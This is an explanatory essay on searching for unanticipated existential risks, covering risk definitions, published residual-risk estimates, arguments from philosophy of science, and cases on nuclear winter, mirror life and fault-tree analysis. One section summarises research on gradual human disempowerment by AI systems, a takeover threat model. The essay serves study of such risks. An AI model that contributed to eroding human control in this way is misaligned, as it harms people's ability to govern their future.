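# Searching for Unanticipated Ways Civilisation Could Fail: A Method in Existential-Risk Analysis

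## What it means to look for failures nobody has predicted

Existential-risk analysis is the study of how humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Researchers in the field usually start from dangers they already understand, such as nuclear war, pandemics or asteroid impact, and ask how likely each one is and what would reduce the risk. A smaller group first writes out, step by step, ways civilisation could fail that no existing theory predicts, and then asks whether any of them deserves attention. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call a version of this practice "speculative pathology". A plainer name is scenario generation, meaning the deliberate production of new scenarios, as distinct from estimating how likely they are.

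### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he specified that he meant the potential for desirable development. By that definition, a stable and miserable world order can count as an existential disaster even if billions of people live in it.

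A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. He thought both would be horrible but did not class them as existential because humanity could eventually recover.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong use two levels of harm in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015) because recovery is hard to judge in advance. The first, the infinite threshold, is harm great enough to set off a collapse of civilisation, meaning a drastic and lasting worldwide fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity. The second, infinite impact, is the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering without recovery. The threshold corresponds roughly to a global catastrophe and infinite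 impact to an existential one.

### One hazard, described three ways

Analysts can describe the same hazard, such as chemical pollution, in very different ways, and much of the dispute over method is about which to prefer.

A general warning says that some broad kind of danger exists or is growing, but not what sequence of events would lead to harm. For example, a general warning about pollution might be that industry releases new compounds faster than toxicologists can study them, and that one of these compounds may some day do enormous harm. This may well be true, but it doesn't identify a compound for regulators to test, and no observation would clearly count against it.

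A mechanism-based model is a risk model built from causes already understood. A toxicologist, for example, takes a compound known to injure the liver, measures how the damage rises with the dose, estimates how much people absorb, and calculates the expected number of illnesses. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that work back from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could produce it, and event trees, which work forward from a single fault. Climate simulations are also mechanism-based models. Judged by its known effects, pollution looks serious but bounded. Pamlin and Armstrong left it off their list of twelve threats to civilisation because they considered its impact limited, and Bostrom left out both the build-up of air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility because he thought them too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster.

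A scenario is a concrete causal sequence of events that ends in a stated outcome, offered as possible and not as a prediction. Pamlin and Armstrong come close to one when they ask, in a single line, whether someone could develop a "super-pollutant" that makes the human race sterile. The line has an outcome but no sequence. An analyst who wanted a scenario would have to supply the steps, perhaps like this:

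- A manufacturer adds a new compound to a coating for food packaging. Adults who swallow traces of it stay healthy, and regulators approve it.
- The compound lasts for decades in soil and water. Within ten years people on every continent carry it.
- In pregnant women it reaches the foetus and damages the cells that would later form eggs or sperm. The children grow up in good health.
- Some twenty-five years after the coating went on sale, those children try to have children of their own and cannot. The compound is still in the water, and the population falls towards extinction unless medicine finds a way round the damage.

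This sequence is an invented illustration, and nothing suggests that such a compound exists, but it gives people something to check. A toxicologist can ask whether approval tests follow the offspring of exposed animals until they breed, and a statistician can ask how early birth records would reveal the problem. The general warning doesn't lead to either question, and the model of liver damage omits this effect because nobody put it in. However, each added step makes the whole sequence less probable, and nobody has data to show by how much.

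### Observed, imagined and not yet imagined

Carpenter and colleagues write about harm from advanced AI, but their way of sorting events applies to any hazard. The first group contains events that have happened, and the second contains events that have not happened but that somebody has imagined and written down. For example, no car bomb has scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta, but a US federal programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from such an attack. The third group contains events that nobody has thought of, which they call *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows".

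Events move between these classes in one direction. An unimagined event becomes imagined when somebody describes it, and an imagined event becomes observed when it occurs. An unimagined event can also occur before anyone describes it, and analysts who generate scenarios hope to describe it first. The same scheme underlies the paper's formal model of catastrophic losses. It assumes perfect memory, meaning that nobody forgets what people have observed or imagined, and that whoever imagines an event records it in enough detail for a decision-maker to use.

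Humanity has neither died out nor suffered a permanent global collapse, so analysts have no past existential catastrophes to study. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would take events that either have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. Smaller disasters provide evidence about parts of the problem. For the rest, analysts rely on imagined events, which include impossibilities as well as real dangers. During the Manhattan Project, for example, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculation showed that it could not.

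Whether a failure counts as unanticipated depends on whose knowledge is considered. Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, gives the example of a man who ignores the news and drives into a hurricane that meteorologists had forecast. The city dwellers who welcomed the motor car as a cure for streets full of horse manure had no such warning available, because on Torres's account climatology did not yet have the theory linking exhaust gases to a warming planet. Torres adds that some dangers may be beyond any human mind, as the workings of an engine are beyond a dog. Here, an unanticipated failure means a way for civilisation to fail that no theory or risk list in use at the time describes. The motorists' case fits this definition, and research or imagination could in principle have helped them. If Torres is right about the limits of the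 mind, no search will find every unanticipated failure.

A risk list can include a category such as pandemics and still miss the specific pandemic that matters. Pamlin and Armstrong describe ecological catastrophe as more of a heading than a specific challenge, because it covers very many sequences of events that are still unknown. They also say that a pandemic could start in an almost unlimited number of ways, and that one bad enough to cross their threshold would most certainly differ from almost all earlier ones. Torres notes that most of the literature treats each disaster as a separate possible future, which can miss the effects of disasters in combination. A severe loss of biodiversity and a regional nuclear war might each be survivable, but together they might push the global ecosystem past a point of no return.

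### Unknown probabilities and unknown events

People often confuse the distinction above with one that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. An event that nobody has conceived of poses a different problem because it is not on the list.

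Asteroids are the ordinary case, in which both the event and its frequency are known. Pamlin and Armstrong estimate that objects at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every twenty million years. Astronomers can track many of the asteroids that might do so. Nuclear war is closer to what Knight called uncertainty. Analysts can describe how such a war would start and what it would destroy, but its probability depends on secret targeting plans and on how a few people behave under stress. Its toll depends on whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, a long global cooling. Nuclear war is still on every list of risks, and more data or better expert judgement would narrow the estimate.

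An unimagined event has no estimate to narrow. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a probability measure requires events that somebody can state and distinguish, and they conclude that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning where nobody can do so. That goes a little too far, because a person can still bet on "a catastrophe from some cause not on this list", which will turn out to be true or false. But that person cannot build up the probability from individual causes or say what the damage would look like.

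### The place the field has kept for the unforeseen

Several authors have made that bet, or at least left room for it. It concerns the residual risk, which is the probability left for failures nobody has yet described.

Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions. Crunches leave humanity alive but permanently stalled, and the other two groups cover advanced futures that turn out narrow or worthless. Each group includes a catch-all entry for "something unforeseen", because he thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had anticipated all the significant risks. He gave no numerical probabilities for these entries, but he ranked the bangs roughly by probability, warning that the order was only a basis for discussion. The unforeseen came seventh of eleven, ahead of natural disease, asteroid impact and runaway global warming.

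Pamlin and Armstrong went further and published numbers. "Unknown consequences" is one of their twelve risks, and their estimates for the next hundred years put it beside familiar hazards:

| Risk | Reaching the infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
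| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |

Pamlin and Armstrong gave no figure for the infinite impact of ecological catastrophe, global system collapse or bad global governance. Among the nine risks that do have a figure, only artificial intelligence, with a range of 0 to 10%, could exceed the unknown category. The asteroid figure is based on a known physical process and a record of past impacts. For unknown consequences, however, they state that actual data do not exist and that the estimates are experts' best guesses, useful as a preliminary order of magnitude. The unknown category covers risks that nobody can yet conceive, but it also includes several that people have already thought of, among them a sterilising pollutant, computer games too addictive to stop playing, and signals that attract hostile aliens.

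In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord separates unforeseen man-made risks from "other" man-made risks, such as nanotechnology, lasting dystopia and radical scientific experiments. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, by the forum writer MichaelA, reproduces and discusses his figures for the next hundred years. Ord puts the unforeseen risks at about 1 in 30 and the "other" risks at about 1 in 50. He puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, so his estimate for unforeseen risks is about 33 times his estimate for either. Unforeseen risks make up a fifth of the total risk, which he puts at one in six.

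Ord called these numbers personal and not completely objective, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For the unforeseen category, that means anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90. MichaelA found even this margin surprisingly narrow for this subject, and a commenter on the post noted that nobody can test Ord's accuracy on events so rare and distant. Ord's 1 in 30 is also about thirty-three times Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1%. Definitions explain some of the gap, since Ord counts dystopias from which humanity never escapes. But Pamlin and Armstrong's category is broader in another way, since it isn't limited to man-made causes. A disagreement this large between careful people suggests that the estimates rest almost entirely on judgement.

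An analyst who wanted firmer ground could try subtraction. Let *T* be the total probability of existential catastrophe in a century, and let *p*₁ to *pₙ* be the probabilities of the causes on the list. If no two causes can both be responsible, the residual risk is

*R* = *T* − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*).

*T* is hard to find without already knowing *R*. An analyst who adds up individual risks to get the total must include a guess for the unforeseen ones, and subtracting the foreseen risks then just gives back that guess. Bostrom therefore distinguished this direct route from indirect ones, which draw on general features of the world. The best-known indirect argument starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable, and if that step still lies ahead of humanity, then most civilisations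 at our stage probably destroy themselves, whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. Bostrom judged that we cannot learn very much from this argument at present, because improbable steps in our evolutionary past could equally well explain why we see no aliens. He thought it would be misguided to put the total below 25%, but labelled this a subjective opinion. Pamlin and Armstrong likewise call such indirect methods very speculative.

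### The three positions

People who accept that residual risk may be large and that nobody can measure it can still disagree about what to do. Advocates of scenario generation want analysts to deliberately construct failures nobody has anticipated, so that at least some are recognised before they happen. Those who prefer mechanism-based models would start with causes that science understands, which allow measurement and correction, and extend the models from there. A third camp relies on general warnings because it doubts that anyone will name the next danger in time. It would put the effort into all-purpose resilience, such as food reserves and refuges, which is supposed to work whatever the cause. The camps disagree about whether deliberate searches find real dangers or only good stories, whether detailed scenarios lead people to overestimate their probability, and whether such scenarios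 change decisions that a plain warning would not. They also disagree about how, if at all, an invented scenario should enter a quantitative risk model.

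## The case for searching beyond existing theories

Advocates of scenario generation claim that today's risk lists omit serious dangers, and that people who deliberately look for these dangers can describe some of them early enough to be useful. The evidence that the lists are incomplete is considerably better than the evidence that a deliberate search would fill the gaps.

### What a list from 1930 would have missed

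In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. The list would have omitted nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. It would also have omitted engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering was first demonstrated in the 1960s by Ord's dating, and artificial intelligence, which scientists did not seriously discuss until the 1950s. The hypothesis of man-made global warming dates back to 1896, but it began to gain support only in the 1960s and was widely recognised as a risk only in the 1980s.

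Ord's estimates also suggest that the more recently discovered risks are greater. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from unaligned artificial intelligence. If this pattern continues, researchers can expect to discover more risks, including some greater than any now on the list.

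Even experts close to a discovery can fail to see it coming. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same year, and the first atomic bombs followed twelve years later. The forum page *Unknown existential risk* warns that ideas people now laugh at may also become real, though it acknowledges that most will not.

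Scientists in 1930 remembered the First World War and the influenza of 1918, so they would probably have named war and pandemics as risks, but they could not have named the hydrogen bomb or engineered viruses, which make war and disease much more dangerous. The number of risks they would have missed therefore depends on whether we count broad categories or specific technologies.

The exercise also counts only the dangers that scientists still accept. A fair count would include those they proposed and later dismissed, such as Teller's idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Many people in the 1950s who expected nuclear war to end humanity had in mind mechanisms that researchers no longer take seriously. Without a count of these discarded ideas, nobody can say what proportion of newly described dangers turn out to be real.

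The rising numbers may partly reflect ignorance. Ord has pointed out in an interview that asteroid impacts look like a plausible way to go extinct if judged only by their size and violence. The estimate falls once one considers that humanity has lasted some 2,000 centuries without such an impact. A ten-year-old technology has no comparable record to lower its estimate. New hazards may therefore look worse than old ones even when they aren't, and estimates of their risk should fall as decades pass without disaster. Bostrom draws the opposite lesson, that humanity's long survival gives little reassurance about the new dangers because they are "threats we have no track record of surviving".

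The trend also may not continue, since it rests on a few cases from a single century of unusually rapid progress in physics, biology and computing. Discoveries could become rarer, or societies could learn to guard against new technologies before they mature, which Ord reportedly gave as his main reason for not setting his figure for unforeseen risks higher. The history is good evidence that today's list of risks is incomplete, but we can't infer much from it about how dangerous the missing risks are.

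It also matters whether a missing danger is already possible. Nuclear winter was possible for decades before anyone described it, and a careful search of existing knowledge could have revealed it sooner. Other dangers depend on future discoveries, and nobody in 1930 could have derived nuclear fission by thinking about war. Some of these dangers can still be anticipated, as people wrote about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and self-replicating nanotechnology long before anyone could build either.

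### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a more general reason to distrust lists. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he examined how scientists reason by elimination, ruling out all but one of the theories they have considered and accepting the one that remains. This works only if the true theory was among those they considered, and Stanford argued that in fundamental science it often was not. Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and then to modern physics. At each stage, he held, the available evidence supported the later theories as strongly as the accepted one, but nobody had yet thought of them. He called the inference from this record to the present the "new induction". *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) restates his conclusion that the historical pattern gives every reason to believe that even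 today's most successful theories have serious rivals nobody has conceived.

Risk analysts also reason by elimination. They might go through the known hazards, find each one unlikely to kill everybody, and conclude that extinction is unlikely. That conclusion holds only if the list is nearly complete, because showing that each listed hazard is improbable doesn't change the risk from hazards not on the list. The forum post *The risk of extinction from non-AI threats seems really low* had this problem. A commenter objected that its author was treating a failure to think of a route to extinction as evidence that no route existed, and asked whether the author had heard of mirror biology. The author conceded the omission and called mirror biology the greatest biological risk they knew of.

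Philosophers have disputed Stanford's induction. The essay *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future. Part 3* (2021), which applies his problem to futures studies, sets out two replies by Stathis Psillos. The first is that theories have changed less radically than Stanford suggests. The second is that modern theories are more precise and have passed more severe tests, so the failures of older, cruder theories are a poor guide to them. Stanford answers that his induction is about scientists, not theories. Even if today's theories are better, he sees little reason to think today's scientists are more imaginative than their greatest predecessors. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber reply that a large, well-connected community may explore possibilities that no individual could. Stanford accepts that communities have grown but doubts that they now come close to exhausting the alternatives.

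*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises a narrower objection. It argues that history does not show that any particular field has plausible unconceived alternatives, but that defenders of current theories must still provide evidence that such alternatives are unlikely. Likewise, the history of nuclear physics cannot show that volcanologists have overlooked something, but anyone who calls a list of risks nearly complete needs a reason for saying so.

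The analogy between theories and dangers has limits. A better rival theory would show that the accepted one is false, but asteroids would remain dangerous even if researchers found ten more dangers. The new dangers would change only the total risk and perhaps the best division of effort. Stanford also confines his claim to alternatives that were scientifically serious and reasonably well supported by the evidence of their time. Anyone can invent a disaster that meets neither condition, so the induction does not support invented disasters in general.

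Stanford's argument could also be used against deliberate searching. If the best scientists of each age could not conceive the most important alternatives, people who write scenarios may do no better. *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future. Part 3* draws roughly this conclusion, warning that an attempt to find only the most important alternatives would fail. But some dangers require no new theory. The essay cites the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom's point that scientists often need elaborate models to derive predictions from a theory, so they can accept a theory without noticing one of its consequences. Searching for such consequences is much more promising than searching for dangers that depend on unknown physics.

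### Creativity and the incentives of science

Scientists may also fail to conceive of alternatives for reasons that could be changed. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues this about existential-risk research in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. He defines an agent's creativity as "proportional to the likelihood of that agent attempting a distant solution", with distance measured from the agent's prior expectations. He would continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, because experience makes him expect the odd numbers, but the series could also be 1 followed by the odd primes, which would make the next number 11. He calls a search cold if it works methodically through answers close to what the searcher expects, and hot if it jumps to remote ones.

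Currie applies the idea to communities as well. A community is creative if its members together are likely to explore a wide range of solutions. Even cautious researchers can do this if they start from widely different assumptions, while bold researchers can fail to if they lose track of what others have tried. In his example from palaeontology, researchers had divided dinosaurs into two main groups by hip shape for over a century. A new analysis in 2017 divided them differently. The critics' reply didn't settle the matter, but researchers could now pursue hypotheses that the old division had ruled out.

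Currie and Stanford both think that modern institutions favour cold searches. On Stanford's account, wealthy amateurs could follow their own curiosity, but the professionals who replaced them in the nineteenth century needed their colleagues' approval to earn a living. After the Second World War, competitive grants gave scientists' peers more power over which projects went ahead. Large laboratories later made many junior researchers' livelihoods depend on a single leader being cautious. Currie adds that only 3–4% of British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, which leaves little room for risky, eccentric research.

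Some of the evidence is experimental. In a 1977 study cited by Stanford, Michael Mahoney found that referees rated a manuscript's methods more highly when they agreed with its perspective. In a study from 2000, reviewers preferred fictitious papers on conventional treatments to equally well-supported papers on unorthodox ones. These results show a bias against unfamiliar ideas in peer review. They are weaker evidence that science used to be more open, because earlier scientific communities admitted hardly anyone without money or a patron.

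Although not every field needs hot searches, Currie thinks that the study of existential risk does, because the events it studies have no precedent, the systems involved are too entangled to examine part by part, and researchers do not yet know which dangers to consider. An extreme solar flare would disable satellites, for example, but the damage to civilisation would depend on how trade, health care and politics failed together. He suggests borrowing from palaeontologists and archaeologists, who construct speculative stories about the past partly because these yield testable hypotheses.

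His definition measures how far a search reaches but not whether it finds anything, and he admits that it does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, uses remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli to question how widely the account applies. Rovelli had complained that theoretical physicists jumped too readily to arbitrary hypotheses, when most great advances came from taking established theories and data seriously. If he is right, a community can search widely and still learn little. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity, conservatism and healthy inquiry are related.

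The objection is serious for people who search for dangers, because there are far more imaginable disasters than real ones. Currie's partial answer is that researchers sometimes want to explore as many possibilities as they can rather than find the single best one. A physicist gains little from trying a hundred wrong theories, but a risk analyst who rejects ninety-nine scenarios and finds one real threat to humanity has done well, if checking takes little effort and the false alarms do no great harm. Currie worries that the public may act rashly on an early claim, or stop listening after several claims prove wrong.

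### From a warning to a sequence of events

Scenarios also have a practical advantage, however many dangers existing theories miss. In the case of the invented packaging compound, for example, regulators could intervene before approving it and look for an early sign, infertility in the offspring of exposed animals. The manufacturer would be the responsible party, and toxicologists could refute the scenario by showing that the compound never reaches the foetus.

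One industrial failure shows why general warnings need specific detail. In 1996 the drug company Abbott launched ritonavir, an effective treatment for HIV. Two years later the same molecule began to crystallise in a form that barely dissolves, so the capsules no longer worked. Each new crystal acted as a seed for more, and staff probably carried the contamination from a plant in Chicago to one in Italy. Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?*, an advocacy essay on hidden weaknesses in civilisation, also reports an estimate that 15 to 45% of marketed small-molecule drugs may have a more stable form that nobody has found. That estimate is still a general warning, because a manufacturer would need to know which drug is at risk, what its other form looks like and how production might trigger it.

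One drawback of detail is that when a specific scenario is refuted, officials may wrongly conclude that the broader risk has been ruled out. Chemists who show that one compound is safe, for example, have not shown that chemicals in general are safe. Whether detail also makes people more likely to act is a separate, empirical question.

One proposal circulated online is to collect every extinction scenario in fiction, however strange, and to mass-produce new ones. Fiction deserves some attention, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel that Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

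The proposal comes with a game meant to show the value of exploration. A player faces 100 possible extinction events sorted into categories, some of them hidden, and on each turn there is a chance that one of the events occurs. Removing a known category takes one turn, and revealing a hidden one takes two. Suppose that 82 events are hidden and 18 are known, each in a category of its own. Clearing the board then takes

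82 × 2 + 82 + 18 = 264 turns,

and the player spends 164 of them, or 62%, on revealing hidden categories.

Even so, when all the categories are the same size, a sensible player clears the known dangers first, because getting rid of a hidden danger takes three turns and getting rid of a known one takes only one. If the hidden categories are all alike, exploring first is better only when each is more than three times as large as the known ones still on the board. The case for exploring is stronger if hidden categories vary widely in size, because the player might uncover a very large one. But the game guarantees that two turns of searching will reveal a real danger, and sceptics doubt that searching would do so in practice. The best evidence on that point is how researchers have found dangers that earlier lists left out.

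### Nuclear winter

For almost forty years after 1945, people argued about whether nuclear war could end humanity without knowing that smoke from the fires might block sunlight, the effect that now dominates the discussion. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and John Birks came across it while writing for a special issue of the environmental journal *Ambio* on the consequences of nuclear war, which gave contributors a reference scenario of how such a war might unfold. They began with a known danger, the damage that nitrogen oxides from the explosions would do to the ozone layer, then realised that burning forests, cities and oil fields would also produce enormous amounts of smoke. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), they estimated that this smoke could block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere for weeks.

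Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues then calculated what this would do to the climate. Members of the group had studied Martian dust storms, volcanic clouds and the dust from large asteroid impacts, and they used similar models for smoke. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), they found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after an exchange of several thousand megatons. Even a much smaller attack could have severe effects if it burned enough cities. Later three-dimensional models gave milder cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

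The discovery gave people in countries far from any target a reason to fear nuclear war, because they could starve. Torchbearer Community cites a 2022 estimate in *Nature Food* that the climate effects of a war between India and Pakistan would kill about two billion people, and those of a war between the United States and Russia about five billion. The research also had some effect on politics, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that it had influenced him.

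A deliberately written scenario did play a part, but it described the war, which people already feared. Specialists discovered the new danger by working out the war's consequences with established chemistry and physics, so this was mainly ordinary research applied to an unusual question. The case also gives some support to general warnings. Ord has remarked that people in the early nuclear age were not misguided to think such a war might end humanity, even though they had not found the right mechanism.

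### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would use the opposite set. For some years it looked like an attractive goal. The magazine article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) describes a 2019 workshop where researchers chose mirror bacteria as a compelling project. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool. That same year, the biochemist Kate Adamala and three other researchers won a $4 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to pursue such work, according to *Scientists Got $4 Million to Build a Doomsday Weapon (And Then Stopped)* (Bhat, 2025).

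According to the online essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had considered the risk from mirror organisms expected them to interact so little with ordinary life that they would be harmless. The later warning was based on the same lack of interaction. Immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all and spread through people, animals, plants and ecosystems.

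The inquiry that led to the warning began partly outside the laboratories where scientists hoped to build such organisms. Ornes reports that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested looking into the risks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research, including work on mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, who was already known for his work on spreading genetic changes through wild populations. Adamala changed her mind over months of conversations with other scientists and stopped her work.

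Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024, with a long supporting technical report. Two of the 38 authors, writing in Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some members had spent years working towards the technology. The group thought that scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. It recommended that nobody do so, even in strictly contained experiments, and asked funders not to support the work. Adamala said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that scientists usually act only after something has happened, and that in this case that would be too late.

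The response has been largely voluntary restraint and discussion. The page *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists follow-up meetings, including ones in Britain and Singapore, to examine the findings and consider how to prevent the risks. In October 2025, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a workshop on biosafety and biosecurity. By 2026, Torchbearer Community was describing coordinated international efforts to halt work towards mirror life. This is quick for a danger that may be decades away, but restraint here means giving up relatively little, because mirror bacteria would have few practical uses.

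The mirror-life case comes closer to a deliberate search than nuclear winter does. People who worked on biological catastrophe asked a question that enthusiasts for mirror life had not pursued, and a funder paid for the answer. But they did not begin by writing out a collapse of civilisation step by step, and the argument became persuasive only when specialists in many fields examined it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that researchers had been considering the dangers of mirror life for decades, although Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing James Smith for 80,000 Hours, remarked how surprising it was to discover a new science that ranked among the greatest threats to humanity. Someone had already imagined the danger, but nobody had worked it out in enough detail to stop a workshop or a grant committee from welcoming the research. Because no mirror cell exists, the warning remains a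 well-supported argument rather than an observed fact.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most recent of the three cases concerns artificial intelligence and relies least on laboratory science. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any machine seizing power. They start from the observation that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to serve ordinary people.

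Artificial intelligence could weaken institutions' dependence on people one decision at a time. A company replaces staff with cheaper systems because its competitors are doing so. As wages shrink, the state draws more of its revenue from automated businesses and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those businesses use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, but eventually humans may have too little economic or political power to reverse the process.

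Kulveit and colleagues argue that the decline would erode the votes, property and AI systems that people would use to stop it, because economic losses weaken political influence, which in turn weakens economic protection. Nobody has shown that this feedback is strong enough to make the loss permanent. The paper's main contribution was to describe a failure that could happen even if engineers solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what their users want.

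Of the three cases, this one most resembles deliberate scenario-building. The paper was written to describe a route to existential catastrophe, and it argues from economics, politics and history, without a new experiment or a detailed simulation. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described a gradual loss of human influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals. The later paper traces a general pattern more than a dated sequence of events, which limits its practical use. Economists can watch for an early sign, such as a falling share of income going to human labour, but no single company or government is responsible for the whole process, and none could stop it alone.

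## The case for starting from known mechanisms

Nobody can yet put a well-founded probability on the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and there is no earlier case to test it against. Analysts who prefer mechanism-based models would give such scenarios lower priority than dangers whose mechanisms researchers already understand.

Large volcanic eruptions show why it helps to start from known mechanisms. Gases from an eruption rise high into the atmosphere and combine with water to form droplets that reflect sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall decreases and harvests fail. Specialists can check each of these links separately, and the geological record gives a rough frequency for eruptions. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) puts the probability of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century,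 and cites estimates that it could cut the food supply of 1 to 2.9 billion people. It adds that no global fund exists specifically to prepare for one. Money spent on an imagined danger may protect nobody, but a government that paid into such a fund would know which danger it was reducing.

### Fault trees and event trees

When a catastrophe has never happened, analysts can still use data about its parts. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) describes how engineers break an accident down into smaller events until they reach ones for which data exist, then calculate the probability of the accident from those events.

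Suppose that a laboratory studies an influenza virus altered to spread easily between people. An analyst wants to know the yearly chance that its work will start a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a common threshold for a global catastrophe. All the figures here are invented. The analyst begins with a fault tree for the escape of the virus:

1. Write the failure at the top: an infected worker goes home without anyone noticing the infection.
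2. Ask what that requires. A worker must catch the virus, and health monitoring must miss it. Both have to happen, so an "and" gate joins them.
3. Ask how a worker could catch the virus. A torn glove could cause it, and so could a failed air filter. Either is enough, so an "or" gate joins them.
4. Put a probability on each event at the bottom. In a given year, a torn glove infects someone with probability 0.006 and a failed filter with probability 0.004. Monitoring misses one infection in ten.
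5. Work back up. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − (0.994 × 0.996), or about 0.01. Multiplying by 0.1 for the missed infection gives 0.001, or one escape in a thousand years.

An event tree takes over from there and works forward, splitting at each point where events could go either way. Suppose that the worker infects other people with probability 0.2, that health authorities fail to contain the outbreak with probability 0.1, and that the resulting pandemic kills a tenth of humanity with probability 0.1. The tree then has four possible endings:

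| Ending | Calculation | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| The worker infects nobody else | 0.001 × 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Authorities contain the outbreak | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.00018 |
| A pandemic kills less than a tenth of humanity | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| A pandemic kills at least a tenth of humanity | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

The endings add up to 0.001, as they should. Even at a yearly risk of one in 500,000 each, fifty such laboratories would have about a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe over a century.

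The trees also help the laboratory choose between precautions. A perfect air filter would remove about 40% of the risk, while monitoring that missed one infection in fifty would remove 80%. A critic who thinks the total is wrong can also point to the number or branch at fault, which is hard to do with a general warning.

But the calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If the filter fails only in power cuts, and the same power cuts disable the monitoring, every infection caused by the filter goes unnoticed. The chance of an escape rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, although none of the probabilities at the bottom of the tree has changed. Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees, account for this dependence by giving the probability of each event for every state of the events that influence it, but the analyst must supply many more numbers. Neither kind of diagram helps with a cause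 that nobody has drawn, and experiments suggest that people easily overlook missing branches.

### How researchers have put numbers on existential hazards

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined how well such methods work for the largest hazards. They reviewed 66 sources and rated ten kinds of method from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour meant making good use of scarce evidence, and accessibility meant that a small research group could apply the method. They also rated how well each method handled uncertainty and how useful its results were for policy. These were informal judgements, and six of them show the general pattern:

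| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
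| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

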